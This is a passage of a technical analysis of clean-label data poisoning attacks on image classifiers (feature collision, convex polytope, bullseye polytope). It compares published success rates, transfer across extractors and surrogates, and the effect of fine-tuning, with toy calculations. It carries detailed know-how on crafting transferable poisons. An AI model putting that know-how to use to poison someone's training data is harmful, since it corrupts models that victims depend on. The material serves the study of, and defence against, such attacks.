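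Convex polytope also improves with more poisons, but it still performs worse than bullseye polytope. With ten poisons, it succeeded in 51.25% of attacks, 6.5 percentage points less than bullseye polytope, and the victims labelled 85.20% of its poisons as ships. Computing the ten poisons took 603 minutes, compared with seven for bullseye polytope.

Frogs and ships are also a slightly easier pair to attack than average. Aghakhani and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of true class and base class, with five targets each, using a version of bullseye polytope that averages the poisons' features over several random variations of each surrogate. The attack succeeded 40.83% of the time overall, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. It was much weaker when the base class was aeroplane or deer.

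### The three attacks on the attacker's own extractor

All of these victims had different weights from the surrogates, so some of the failures come from mismatched features. The gap between the attacks is much larger when the victim trains a new head on exactly the attacker's extractor. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time, convex polytope 33%, and bullseye polytope 85%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, feature collision succeeded 49% of the time, and Aghakhani and colleagues reproduce benchmark figures of 14% for convex polytope and 100% for bullseye polytope.

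Two later groups found the same gap between feature collision and bullseye polytope. Han and colleagues ran twenty attacks at each of three perturbation budgets. Feature collision succeeded in 15% of them at 8 out of 255, 25% at 16 and 35% at 22, while bullseye polytope stayed between 95% and 100%. The percentages are rough with only twenty attacks, but the pattern is what we would expect from the count of feature equations. A looser budget helps feature collision because it has too little freedom, whereas bullseye polytope already has enough.

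Xu and colleagues chose their targets by difficulty. They trained many clean heads and selected the images that these heads had recognised most and least consistently during training, leaving out any that a finished head got wrong. On the hardest targets, collision succeeded 1.2% of the time and bullseye polytope 49.8%. On the easiest, the rates were 28.4% and 94.7%. Collision raised the head's average confidence in the base class by only 0.04 on the hard targets, against 0.48 for bullseye polytope. Success is therefore far from certain even when the attacker has the extractor, and an average over random targets doesn't show how much success depends on the image.

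These differences more likely arise because the attacks vary in how closely they can meet their own conditions within the budget, and in how well the head then fits the poisons. The proposition alone can't explain them, because an exact collision would satisfy it as well as an exact bullseye. Features also don't shift on a shared frozen extractor, so a central position has no drift to protect against. Convex polytope's poor result on TinyImageNet, below that of collision, also suggests that a looser condition doesn't guarantee a better attack. The optimiser has to use the extra freedom well, and if the coefficients collapse onto a few poisons, the others are wasted.

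### Any linear head, but only one feature space

The polytope attacks are less general than an exact collision, which also works on nonlinear heads, because the hull condition works only for linear heads. A head with its own hidden layer could label (1, 3) and (3, 1) as ships and still label a small region around (2, 2) as frog. This limitation doesn't matter for victims who train an ordinary final layer.

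The guarantee has a stricter limit in the features themselves. The proposition concerns vectors computed by one particular φ. Some changes of φ are harmless. If another extractor's features were φ'(x) = Aφ(x) + a, for a fixed matrix A and vector a, then

Σ c_j φ'(x_j) = A Σ c_j φ(x_j) + a = At + a = φ'(x_t),

where x_j is the j-th poison image. The target would lie in the new hull with the same coefficients, so rotating, stretching or shifting the whole feature space does the attack no harm. But networks trained separately don't generally differ by such a simple map, and neither does one network before and after further training. Once the map bends the space, a frog that was the exact average of five ships need not be near any average of them. Both papers respond by computing the poisons on many surrogates and, for victims who also train the extractor, by imposing the same condition at several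 layers. These measures make it more likely that the target stays close to the hull, but the proposition no longer guarantees anything about a victim whose features the attacker has not computed.

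## Must the victim have the same weights, or only a similar extractor?

A victim who trains only a new head may use a different frozen extractor from the attacker's. Since the victim's features don't change during training, any drop in the poison's success must come from the mismatch between the two extractors.

### The same poisons on other extractors

To make this comparison, the frozen-extractor part of the 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2 models pre-trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 different classes. The attacker receives the ResNet-18 and may change each pixel value in 25 images by up to 8 out of 255. The victim trains a head for 40 epochs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class, so the poisons make up 1% of the training set and 10% of the base class. Each attack gets 100 trials,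 with targets and base classes chosen at random but kept the same across attacks.

The white-box victim uses the attacker's own ResNet-18. The black-box figure is the average over victims that use the VGG11 or the MobileNetV2. In the TinyImageNet version, the attacker has a VGG16 pre-trained on half of the 200 classes, and the victim trains a head on the other half with 250 poisons. The black-box victims there use a ResNet-34 or a MobileNetV2.

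These black-box tests change the architecture and the weights together. Aghakhani and colleagues separated the two by taking the published CIFAR-10 poisons and testing them on another ResNet-18 with different weights. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: the attacker's ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: another ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: other architectures | TinyImageNet: the attacker's VGG16 | TinyImageNet: other architectures |
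|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 6 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 10 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

Almost all of the drop in attack success comes from changing the weights alone. Bullseye polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 10% when the victim has the same architecture but different weights, and changing the architecture as well lowers it only slightly further. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, where the three attacks succeeded between 4% and 8% of the time. With 100 trials, the standard error on such rates is two or three percentage points, so these results are no evidence that knowing the architecture helps an attacker who has only one surrogate.

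The differences between the attacks also shrink. Bullseye polytope leads convex polytope by 52 points on the shared extractor but by three on the other ResNet-18. Most of its gain from placing the target so accurately is therefore specific to the network the attacker used to craft the poisons.

The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. An appendix to the benchmark paper lists lower CIFAR-10 success rates for feature collision (16% white-box and 3.5% black-box) and convex polytope (24% and 4.5%). For feature collision on TinyImageNet, the online results page of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives a black-box rate of 32%, while the paper gives 2%. The 32 is probably a misprint, because the paper gives this result an error margin that it uses only for cases with fewer than five successes or failures. The white-box rates also depend on the size of the training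 set. When the training set grew but the share of poisoned images stayed at 1%, convex polytope's success rate fell from 33% with 25 poisons to 4% with 500.

### How much of this is ordinary error?

A head trained on 2,500 images makes many mistakes even without poison, and some happen to give the target the base label. Neither Schwarzschild and colleagues nor Aghakhani and colleagues reports how often this happens, so the table has no baseline. But we can estimate it from the accuracy of clean heads on the benchmark's extractors, which is 80.4% with the ResNet-18, 79.5% with the MobileNetV2 and 75.0% with the VGG11.

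The ResNet-18 victim gets 19.6% of test images wrong. If the base class is chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, the victim will predict it in one in nine of these mistakes on average, even if it predicts some wrong classes more often than others. This gives a floor of about 2.2% (19.6/9) for the attack's success rate, and about 2.5% for the other two architectures.

On the other ResNet-18, the three attacks exceed the floor by roughly 4, 5 and 8 percentage points. If the true rate were 2.2%, six or more successes in 100 trials would occur in about one in forty experiments, and ten or more in fewer than one in a thousand. Bullseye polytope therefore seems to transfer a little, but the evidence that feature collision transfers is weak. All attacks use the same 100 pairs of target and base class, so an unusually confusable set of pairs would raise all the rates together. The clean-label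 backdoor attack, which adds a patch to the target and barely works in this benchmark, scored 5% on both the attacker's ResNet-18 and the other one. That is close to feature collision's 6%, although the backdoor attack is an imperfect control because the patch can change the prediction.

The floor is lower on TinyImageNet because, with 100 classes, even a head that was always wrong would pick a random base class only about 1% of the time (1 in 99). Bullseye polytope's 10.5% is well above that, but the older attacks' 2% and 1% are indistinguishable from it.

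In their tests on networks trained from scratch, Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by removing every pair for which the clean model already predicts the base class. This removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, or 12.6%. That share would greatly overstate the benchmark's floor, because half of their targets were the images hardest for clean networks to classify.

### Eighteen surrogates instead of one

The attack papers report much better transfer to frozen extractors. Zhu and colleagues computed five poisons on all eighteen surrogates and tested them on eight victims. Six victims had the same architectures as the surrogates but different random seeds, and the other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker had not used. Convex polytope attacks succeeded about half the time or more on most victims. Feature collision attacks, computed on the same eighteen surrogates, never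 succeeded more than 50% of the time on any victim.

When Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the experiment, convex polytope succeeded 37.25% of the time after 800 rounds, compared with the 42.5% given earlier for bullseye polytope. When they also averaged each surrogate's features over three random variations, bullseye polytope led convex polytope by an average of 7.44 percentage points over the whole run. At a clean accuracy of about 92%, ordinary mistakes would produce only about one success in a hundred attempts if frogs and ships are typical classes.

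An attacker therefore does not strictly need the victim's exact weights, but without them needs a substitute, which here was a varied set of networks. Zhu and colleagues treat transfer as a generalisation problem. The surrogates are like a training sample and the victim is like a test case, so poisons computed on a single surrogate overfit to it.

"Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets" adds variety without training more networks by keeping dropout on while computing the poisons. Dropout turns off each neuron at random with a fixed probability, so every round of the optimisation uses a slightly different version of each surrogate. In the plotted example, dropout greatly lowered the loss that convex polytope could reach on the victim, and lowered it less for feature collision.

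Counting equations, as before, suggests why feature collision gains less from a collection of surrogates. Suppose each of the eighteen networks returned 512 features. To collide with the target in all of them, each poison would have to satisfy 9,216 equations with 3,072 pixel values. Bullseye polytope has to satisfy these equations only once for all five poisons, which together have 15,360 pixel values. Several of the networks return more than 512 features, so neither attack is likely to have an exact solution, but bullseye polytope always has a fifth as many equations to satisfy for the same five poisons.

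### Budget, surrogates and pre-training data

The attack papers' perturbation budget, about three times the benchmark's, explains only part of the gap between success rates near 50% and those below 10%. At a budget close to the benchmark's, Aghakhani and colleagues' bullseye poisons still reached 33% with all eighteen surrogates, compared with 10% with one.

The number of surrogates matters more for transfer than the budget. Zhu and colleagues' budget of five poisons and 500 training images does little when the attacker has only one surrogate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the convex polytope attack with that budget and a single ResNet-18 surrogate, it succeeded 88% of the time against a victim sharing that extractor and 16% against a MobileNetV2.

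Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the benchmark with poisons computed on several architectures at once, and with more poisons in the same 2,500 images. Each cell gives the success rate in percent on the attacker's own extractor, then on the black-box victims:

| Attack | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one surrogate | 23 / 7 | 59 / 5 | 93 / 17 |
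| Feature collision, several surrogates | 17 / 19.5 | 40 / 33 | 79 / 69 |
| Convex polytope, one surrogate | 24 / 8 | 38 / 2.5 | 49 / 5 |
| Convex polytope, several surrogates | 22 / 22 | 33 / 28 | 47 / 37 |

With one surrogate, adding poisons greatly improves feature collision on the shared extractor but helps much less on other networks. Adding surrogates somewhat lowers both attacks' success on the attacker's own network but raises their black-box success by a factor of about three to eleven. So feature collision can transfer if the attacker has enough surrogates and poisons. But 250 poisons is as many images as the victim has of the base class, and few attackers could place that many. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't name the networks in the collection. If it included the victims' architectures, some of these black-box results are really grey-box.

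The effect of pre-training data is harder to assess. In the main experiments of both attack papers, the surrogates and the victim's extractor learned from the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by pre-training the victims on 2,400 images per class and the surrogates on a different 2,400 per class. The success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and bullseye polytope lost nearly all of its lead. When half of the surrogates' images were also in the victims' training data, bullseye polytope led by 5.82 percentage points. The surrogates were trained on the same number of images in both versions, so the smaller training set alone can't explain why the lead shrank.

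Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with twelve surrogates and concluded, more optimistically, that convex polytope may remain powerful without access to the victim's data. The two papers' results are consistent, since a rate of 20% to 25% is far above the ordinary error rate. In Zhu and colleagues' test without overlap, large networks such as DenseNet121 were easier to fool than small ones such as MobileNetV2, which they suggest is because large networks overfit more to the poisoned set.

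Shared pre-training data can't fully explain the gap, because the benchmark's networks were also all pre-trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-100. The classes in the pre-training data may matter more. The attack papers' extractors had already learned to recognise frogs and ships before anyone trained a new head on those classes, which could lead separately trained networks to represent such pictures similarly. Pre-training on CIFAR-100 doesn't require an extractor to separate those two classes. No experiment here varies the pre-training classes alone, so their share of the gap is unknown.

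### When are two extractors similar enough?

If an affine map φ'(x) = Aφ(x) + a turns the surrogate's features into the victim's, the target stays in the poisons' hull, as shown earlier. The matrix A need not be invertible, or even square, so the two networks may have different numbers of features. Any such map also preserves exact collisions, since it sends equal features to equal features.

The map has to hold on the poisons and the target, but requiring it only there would be uninformative. If none of five poisons' feature vectors is an affine combination of the other four, some affine map always carries them to whatever five vectors the victim's network computes. That map also carries the target to its feature vector in the victim's network exactly when the same weighted average of the poisons still gives the target there, which is what we wanted to find out. "Similar" is an informative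 condition only if one map fits both ordinary photographs and the altered ones.

Real networks will fit such a map only approximately. Call the error on an image x

e(x) = φ'(x) − Aφ(x) − a.

With t and p_j computed in the surrogate, and t' and p'_j for the same images in the victim's extractor, substitution gives

t' − Σ c_j p'_j = A(t − Σ c_j p_j) + e(x_t) − Σ c_j e(x_j).

The constant a cancels because the coefficients add up to 1. The attacker can make the first term on the right small by optimising on the surrogate. The other two terms depend on the victim's network, and further work on a single surrogate cannot reduce them. The tolerance condition for a target outside the hull implies that the attack still succeeds if the whole sum is short enough compared with the poisons' leads in the victim's head.

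The formula suggests another reason for equal coefficients. If the poisons' errors all have length σ and point in unrelated directions, their weighted average has a length of about σ√(Σ c_j²). This is 0.45σ for five equal coefficients, but 0.90σ if one poison has a coefficient of 0.9 and the other four share the rest. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the poisons share, though. For example, if every altered ship stays closer to the other ships in the victim's features than in the surrogate's, the altered ships' average does too.

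### Why altered images break the similarity

Two extractors could produce nearly the same features for every clean photograph but different features for the poisons, because the attacker searches for pixel changes to which the surrogate is unusually sensitive. Pre-training on ordinary photographs does little to make two networks respond to such changes in the same way.

A simple linear example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a feature is u · x in the surrogate and u' · x in the victim, where x is the vector of pixel values. Let u = s + q and u' = s + q', where s is common to both networks, and q and q' are perpendicular to s, to each other and to every natural photograph. The two features then have the same value on every natural photograph. Let s have length 1, and let q and q' each have length 3.

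An attacker who may change the pixels by a total length L moves the surrogate's feature furthest by changing them along u. This change moves the surrogate's feature by √10 L, or 3.16L, but the victim's by only L/√10, or 0.32L. The affine map between the two features is the identity, and its error is zero on every photograph and 2.85L on the poison. In the victim's feature space, the poison has covered only a tenth of the distance to the frog and is still close to a ship, so the head can label it "ship" without affecting the frog's label.

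The same example shows the effect of using several surrogates. With m surrogates, each with its own q, the attacker changes the pixels along the average of their weight vectors. The common part s stays, while the private parts partly cancel. Each surrogate's feature now moves by √(1 + 9/m) L and the victim's by L/√(1 + 9/m). For m = 18 these are 1.22L and 0.82L, so each surrogate's feature moves less than it did with a single surrogate, and the victim's moves more than twice as far. In the benchmark, using several surrogates likewise lowered white-box success and raised black-box success. Real extractors aren't linear, and these lengths are invented, so the example explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

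The common part can't be zero in practice, because some poisons do transfer. Zhu and colleagues base their attack on earlier evidence that networks trained on the same data share some of the directions in which small changes cause misclassification. If training images help determine those directions, networks whose training data overlaps less would have a smaller common part, which would fit the drop to between 20% and 25%.

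*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) addresses a different question but supports the idea that networks differ most in their response to such changes. It compares networks that predict how brain regions respond to pictures, and identifies the small image changes that most alter each network's predictions. Among standard networks that predicted brain responses equally well, the leading directions of change were almost perpendicular, and the wider sets of such directions overlapped little. Predicted brain responses aren't the features that a classifier's head receives, but the finding matches the linear example, in which two networks respond similarly to photographs but are sensitive to different perturbations.

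A general similarity score may miss this difference. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares convolutional networks, the same family as all the extractors here, and tests how well images altered to fool one network also fool the others. The overall similarity of the networks' layer activations varied little, but the success of the transferred attacks varied a lot between networks and methods, so this score alone can't explain the differences in success. These were evasion attacks, which only have to push an image across an existing boundary, so a poison that must reach a particular place in feature space probably needs closer agreement between the networks.

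Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it, seems to make networks more like one another. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, networks robust to small changes shared more of their sensitive directions with one another, but only a modest part with standard networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks of different architectures were highly consistent with each other, but their similarity to standard networks dropped substantially.

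A poison computed on one robust extractor might transfer better to another, because robust extractors respond to altered images in more similar ways. But the same change in pixels also moves an image's features less in a robust extractor, so the attacker would find it harder to bring a ship's features close to the frog's.

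## What happens to the collision when the victim also trains the features?

If the victim fine-tunes the attacker's own extractor end to end, the collision is present at the start, because the altered ship and the frog have nearly the same feature vector before the first training step. Training then changes the features, so the attack works only if the weight changes that move the altered ship to the ship side of the boundary also move the frog there.

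### The head's gradient matches, but the extractor's does not

Cross-entropy training starts from the prediction error. For an image x, the error e_k of class k is the probability that the network gives to k, minus 1 if k is the image's label. The loss ℓ then has these gradients:

∂ℓ/∂w_k = e_k φ(x) for the head, and

∂ℓ/∂θ = J(x)ᵀ g, with g = Σ e_k w_k, for the extractor.

Here θ is the extractor's weights, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features of x with respect to those weights. Each entry is the rate at which one feature changes as one weight changes.

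For the head, a colliding poison is equivalent to the frog photograph labeled "ship", because the feature vectors and the errors are the same. The vector g is then the same too, but the extractor's gradient also contains J(x), which differs between the two images. Their different pixels produce the same feature vector through different activations in the earlier layers, so a weight that strongly affects one image's feature vector may hardly affect the other's.

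One training step on the poison, with learning rate η, changes the extractor's weights by −η J(x_p)ᵀ g. For a small step, this change lowers the poison's loss by about

η ‖J(x_p)ᵀ g‖²,

and it lowers the loss that the frog would have under the label "ship" by about

η (J(x_t)ᵀ g) · (J(x_p)ᵀ g).

This step always moves the poison towards the ships, but its effect on the frog depends on the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the frog also moves towards the ships. If they are perpendicular, the frog stays where it is, and if they are opposed, it moves deeper into its own class. The feature-collision objective does not control this angle. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made the angle the attacker's objective and calculated it over the weights of all layers.

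### A toy extractor with one weight

A small example shows how a collision comes apart. Describe each image by two numbers, u and v, and let the extractor compute a single feature,

f = u + a v, with a = 10.

The number u measures something a person can see, and v measures the strength of a faint pattern that natural photographs don't contain. The head labels an image "ship" if f is negative and "frog" if f is positive. The base image is (−1, 0), with f = −1, and the target is (1, 0), with f = 1. The attacker adds a little of the pattern to the base image to get the poison (−1, 0.2). Its feature is f = u + 10v = −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, so it collides with the target.

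With a fixed at 10, every head gives the poison and the target the same label. If the victim also trains a, training on the poison's label "ship" lowers the poison's feature f. The derivative of f with respect to a is v, which is 0.2 for the poison and 0 for the target, so training lowers f by lowering a. Once a falls below 5, the poison is back on the ship side, while the target still has f = 1.

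The head also trains, and at first it responds more strongly. Let the lead of "ship" over "frog" be b − w f, with w = 1 and b = 0. In units of the learning rate times the prediction error, one step on the poison raises the poison's lead by 2.04 and the target's by 2.00, and only the extra 0.04 comes from a. Clean frogs at (1, 0) push the head back whenever it starts to mislabel them, but they don't affect a because their v is 0. Once the poison's and clean frogs' effects on the head balance, only a still changes, and it keeps falling until the head labels the poison correctly. If the victim stops training before then, the attack may still succeed.

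Now suppose the attacker first blends 30% of the target into the base image. The mixture is (−0.4, 0), and adding only v = 0.14 makes it collide with the target. To move this poison, (−0.4, 0.14), back to the ship side, training has to lower a below 0.4/0.14, or about 2.86. That is a larger drop than without blending, and each step lowers a by 30% less for the same prediction error, so moving the poison back takes about twice as many steps.

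In this example, the blend delays the separation but can't move the target towards the ships, because changing a doesn't affect the target. In a real network, many weights affect both the poison and the target, so the target can move too.

### One poison goes back to its class

Shafahi and colleagues looked for such a separation in a scaled-down AlexNet, an early type of convolutional network, with 192 features. The pre-trained network correctly classified all its training images and 74.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The target was an aeroplane and the base image a frog, and the attacker ran 12,000 rounds to make the single poison.

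When the feature vectors are plotted on a plane chosen to show the two classes as far apart as possible, the poison overlaps with the target aeroplane before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the poison is back among the frogs, the target is still among the other aeroplanes, and the head's decision boundary has hardly moved.

Shafahi and colleagues explain that the poison exploits imperfections in the filters of the early layers, and that training on the correctly labelled poison repairs them. They compare this to adversarial training, because the victim is in effect training the network on an altered frog labelled "frog", which makes it harder to fool with such frogs. Training on the poison therefore works against the computation that produced it. Their evidence supports a repair somewhere in the extractor, because the features moved and the head did not. It doesn't show that the repair was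 in the early layers, because neither the plot nor the boundary's angle shows which weights changed. In the toy example, the repair happens in the only weight available.

### Fifty poisons with a faint copy of the target

To stop the network from separating the poisons from the target, Shafahi and colleagues first blended the target into each base image:

new base = γ × target + (1 − γ) × base,

with an opacity γ of 20% or 30%. They call this a watermark. They then optimised each blended image to collide with the target as before, and used many poisons made from different base images.

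With a bird as the target and dogs as base images, the success rate rose steadily as the number of poisons increased from 1 to 70. It reached about 60% with 50 poisons at 30% opacity, and lower opacity reduced it. Each number of poisons had 30 trials, so the 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Fifty poisons are only about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

With aeroplanes as targets and frogs as base images, attacks using 50 poisons succeeded against 53% of random targets and 70% of the 50 aeroplanes the network had recognised with the least confidence. This only weakly supports the idea that outliers are easier targets. If the 53% also comes from 30 trials, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

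In the successful attacks, the features of the poisons moved towards the base class and the target's features moved with them. A simple estimate of the gradients suggests why this requires both the watermark and a variety of base images. The estimate treats images as vectors of equal length, assumes that unrelated images are perpendicular, and ignores the small optimised changes. If the error signal from the layers above is the same for every image, each image's gradient for the weights that act directly on the pixels is proportional to the image. The gradient of one poison with a 30% watermark then has a cosine of 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.7²), or 0.39, with the target's gradient. For fifty poisons made from fifty different images, the watermarks add up to 15 copies of the target, while the base images add up to a length of only 0.7 × √50, or 4.9, because they are perpendicular. This raises the cosine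 of the summed gradient to 0.95. Fifty poisons made from the same image would still give 0.39. Real frog images are not perpendicular to one another, so the benefit of variety must be smaller than this estimate.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker leaves out one of the three ingredients. They attacked one aeroplane with 50 poisons and plotted the features during the first two passes over the data. The full attack succeeded, and the features moved mostly in the first pass. The attack failed when all the poisons came from the same frog, and also when the attacker left out either the optimisation or the watermark.

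All three failures fit the calculations above. A watermarked image that the attacker doesn't optimise has f = −0.4 in the toy example, so the network already labels it correctly and training on it changes little. Without the watermark, little aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's, and without different base images, the features of the one frog dominate the sum. But the experiment covers a single target, which the network gave only about a 70% probability of being an aeroplane, and Shafahi and colleagues give no success rates for the reduced attacks. The experiment shows that this attack needed all three ingredients, but other attacks on fine-tuned networks might not.

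The watermark also makes it harder to call the attack clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a person often can't recognise a 30% watermark in a CIFAR-10 image, but concede that the frogs with aeroplane watermarks don't always look clean.

### Did the boundary stay still because the features could move?

Shafahi and colleagues also measured how far the poisons turned the head's decision boundary by comparing a network trained on clean data with one trained on clean and poisoned data. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees in the dog-versus-fish experiment with the frozen extractor, but by only a fraction of a degree in the fine-tuned AlexNet, even with 50 poisons. They conclude that the attack works by turning the boundary past the target when the extractor is frozen, and by moving the target's features across a nearly fixed boundary when the whole network trains.

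The two measurements differ in much more than freezing:

| | Frozen extractor | End-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | InceptionV3 | Small AlexNet |
| **Clean training data** | 1,800 ImageNet photographs in two classes | The CIFAR-10 training set, ten classes |
| **Poisons** | 1 | 1 or 50 |
| **Starting values of the head** | Random | Pre-trained |
| **Learning rate** | 0.01 | 0.0000185 |
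| **Passes over the data** | 100 | 10 |
| **Average turn of the boundary** | 23 degrees | Fractions of a degree |

The learning rate alone could account for much of the gap. Both experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. Ten passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 3,900 steps, so a weight in the fine-tuned head could move by about 0.07 at most. At the frozen experiment's learning rate, a weight can move that far in eight steps.

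The starting values matter too. The pre-trained head already separated the ten classes and needed only a correction, while the random head had to learn its whole boundary with the poison present from the start. The dog-and-fish head also had more weights than training images. The 1,801 feature vectors leave at least 247 of the 2,048 directions in feature space unconstrained, and in those directions a trained head largely keeps its random starting values. Two heads trained on the same clean data from different starting values would therefore be at an angle to each other. If the clean and poisoned heads started from different values, some of the 23 degrees between them comes from that difference and not from the poison. Shafahi and colleagues don't report the angle between two clean heads, which would show how large that share is.

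We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that freezing the extractor makes the boundary turn. The evidence that the features change is better because it comes from within the fine-tuning experiment, where the target's features moved into the base class while the boundary barely turned. Even there, the angle is an incomplete measure of the head, since the offsets b_k can shift a boundary without turning it.

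The contributions of the head and the features can be separated exactly. Let d = w_B − w_k be the difference between the head's weight vectors for the base class and the target's true class, and c = b_B − b_k the difference between the offsets. With primes for the values after poisoned training, the target's lead changes by

(d' − d) · φ(x_t) + (c' − c) + d' · (φ'(x_t) − φ(x_t)).

The first two terms give the new head's output on the old features, and the last gives what the change in the features adds. With a frozen extractor the last term is zero, so the poison can act only on the head. In a fine-tuned network all the terms can contribute, and swapping the old and new heads and extractors would show which of them matters. If the old head on the new extractor classifies the aeroplane as a frog, the change in the features is enough to explain the attack. If only the new head on the old extractor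 makes that error, the change in the head is responsible. The baseline would have to be clean fine-tuning, which also changes both parts. In Shafahi and colleagues' successful attacks the boundary barely moved, which suggests that the old head would have made the same error on the new features, but they don't report this test.

### Surrounding the target in several layers

The polytope attacks also mostly fail when the victim trains the features. Zhu and colleagues aimed their convex polytope attack at the last hidden layer, as before, but let the victims fine-tune the whole network on the 500 images until they overfitted. The attack almost never succeeded. Aghakhani and colleagues put its success rate below 5%, compared with about half for the same kind of attack on frozen extractors.

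Neither the frozen nor the fine-tuned victims had the surrogates' weights, so this comparison tests the effect of freezing more directly than the comparison of angles does. It doesn't isolate that effect perfectly, because the attacker used twelve surrogates against the fine-tuned victims instead of eighteen, and those victims used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. But Zhu and colleagues also used the same twelve surrogates against frozen extractors, and the poisons did transfer, so having fewer surrogates is unlikely to explain a drop to almost zero.

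Zhu and colleagues suggest that a deep network generalises well enough to learn the difference between the altered ships and the frog. Consistent with this, the attack did best on ResNet-18, which should generalise less well, and never succeeded on ResNet-50. The attacker's surrogates included ResNet-50's architecture but not ResNet-18's, so ResNet-50 should have been the easier victim if mismatched features were the main obstacle. But the attack succeeded on so few of the 50 targets per network that the ranking may be due to chance.

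The hull condition suggests that the victim has little to correct. If the frog lies in the hull of the poisons and the pre-trained head still labels it "frog", the head must give at least one poison a label other than "ship", because by the proposition about convex hulls, if it labeled every poison "ship", it would label the frog "ship" too. The poisons that the head already labels "ship" have small errors and hardly affect training. The victim only has to move the others back to the ship side, and the frog may then lie outside the hull.

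Both groups responded by imposing their condition at several depths. They divided each surrogate into blocks and added up the distances between the target and the weighted average of the poisons at the output of each block. With this change, Zhu and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates.

If the poison and the target had identical activations after some layer, every later layer would receive the same input for both images, so only changes to the layers up to that point could separate them. A collision in the last hidden layer therefore gives the attack the least protection, because changes to any layer of the extractor can undo it. Geiping and colleagues point out that a poison with exactly the target's pixels has the right gradient at every setting of the weights. A watermark brings the poison closer to this case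 by making the images more alike before the first layer.

This guarantee doesn't extend to polytopes. If the target's activations in an early layer are the average of the poisons' activations, the nonlinear layers that follow need not preserve the average, so the attack has to impose the condition again at each depth. It can rarely meet the condition exactly in the early layers, because the first stage of a ResNet-18 turns a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 numbers, while five poisons have only 15,360 pixel values in total. The attack can still bring the average closer to the target's activations in those layers, and the results suggest that this is often enough.

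Zhu and colleagues give two further reasons why the early layers help. A linear classifier on early features generalises less well, so the target is more likely to fall outside its own class there. A surrogate cut off at several depths also acts like several different surrogates, which makes the poisons less specific to any one network.

Bullseye polytope gained more from the multi-layer approach than convex polytope. After 1,500 rounds, Aghakhani and colleagues' multi-layer version beat multi-layer convex polytope by an average of 18.25 percentage points over eight victims, and by 26.75 points when it averaged three random variations of each surrogate. On frozen extractors, bullseye polytope led by only 7.44 points. One possible explanation is that a target in the centre of the poisons can drift further before leaving the polytope, which would matter more when training moves the features.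 None of these experiments tests that explanation separately for fine-tuned victims.

GoogLeNet resisted the multi-layer attacks of both groups. Its architecture was not among the twelve surrogates, and they attribute the resistance to its design differing more from the surrogates than the other victims' designs do. That is plausible, because bullseye polytope clearly beat convex polytope on three other networks the attacker had not used, by about 18 points on average, or 24 with the random variations. But this explanation doesn't separate the effect of the mismatch between extractors from the effect of training. Testing multi-layer poisons on a fine-tuned GoogLeNet, with other GoogLeNets among the surrogates, would help to separate the two, but neither group reports such a test.

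In one test, Aghakhani and colleagues took networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and let the victims fine-tune them on pictures from a new source, as many real users would. The new pictures were photographs of cars from many angles. With one photograph of the target car, bullseye polytope succeeded 51% of the time and convex polytope 34%. On frozen extractors, bullseye polytope with one photograph had succeeded only about 33% of the time. Fine-tuning the features therefore doesn't always protect the victim better than freezing them, at least when the attacker has prepared for it.

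### A 92% success rate and what it depended on

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) reported the highest success rate for feature collision against end-to-end fine-tuning, with the attack succeeding in 92 of 100 trials. They reproduced the AlexNet experiment with 50 poisons, a 30% watermark and no hard limit on pixel changes. The victims started from the attacker's weights and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes.

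This is well above the 53% to 60% of the original experiments, although the victims trained for twice as long at about the same learning rate. Longer training should give the extractor more opportunity to separate the poisons from the target, so it doesn't explain the higher rate. The class pairs don't explain it either. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose them at random, but when they used only aeroplanes as targets and frogs as base images, the rate was 80%, still above the original 53%. Some of their poison images were also visibly damaged, so their optimisation may have changed the pixels more than the original did.

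Changing one part of the set-up at a time had large effects:

| Change to the experiment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Pre-training with normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42% |
| Pre-training with normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51% |
| No pixel may change by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% |
| Mirrored target photograph at test time | 7% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 4% |

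Normalisation rescales the pixel values, augmentation adds random crops and mirror images, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is a simpler optimiser than Adam. With normalisation and augmentation, feature collision did slightly better against SGD than against Adam in Schwarzschild and colleagues' own results, although they write that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Something about normalisation and augmentation accounts for the drop in the attack's success. Normalisation and augmentation also raised the AlexNet's test accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD.

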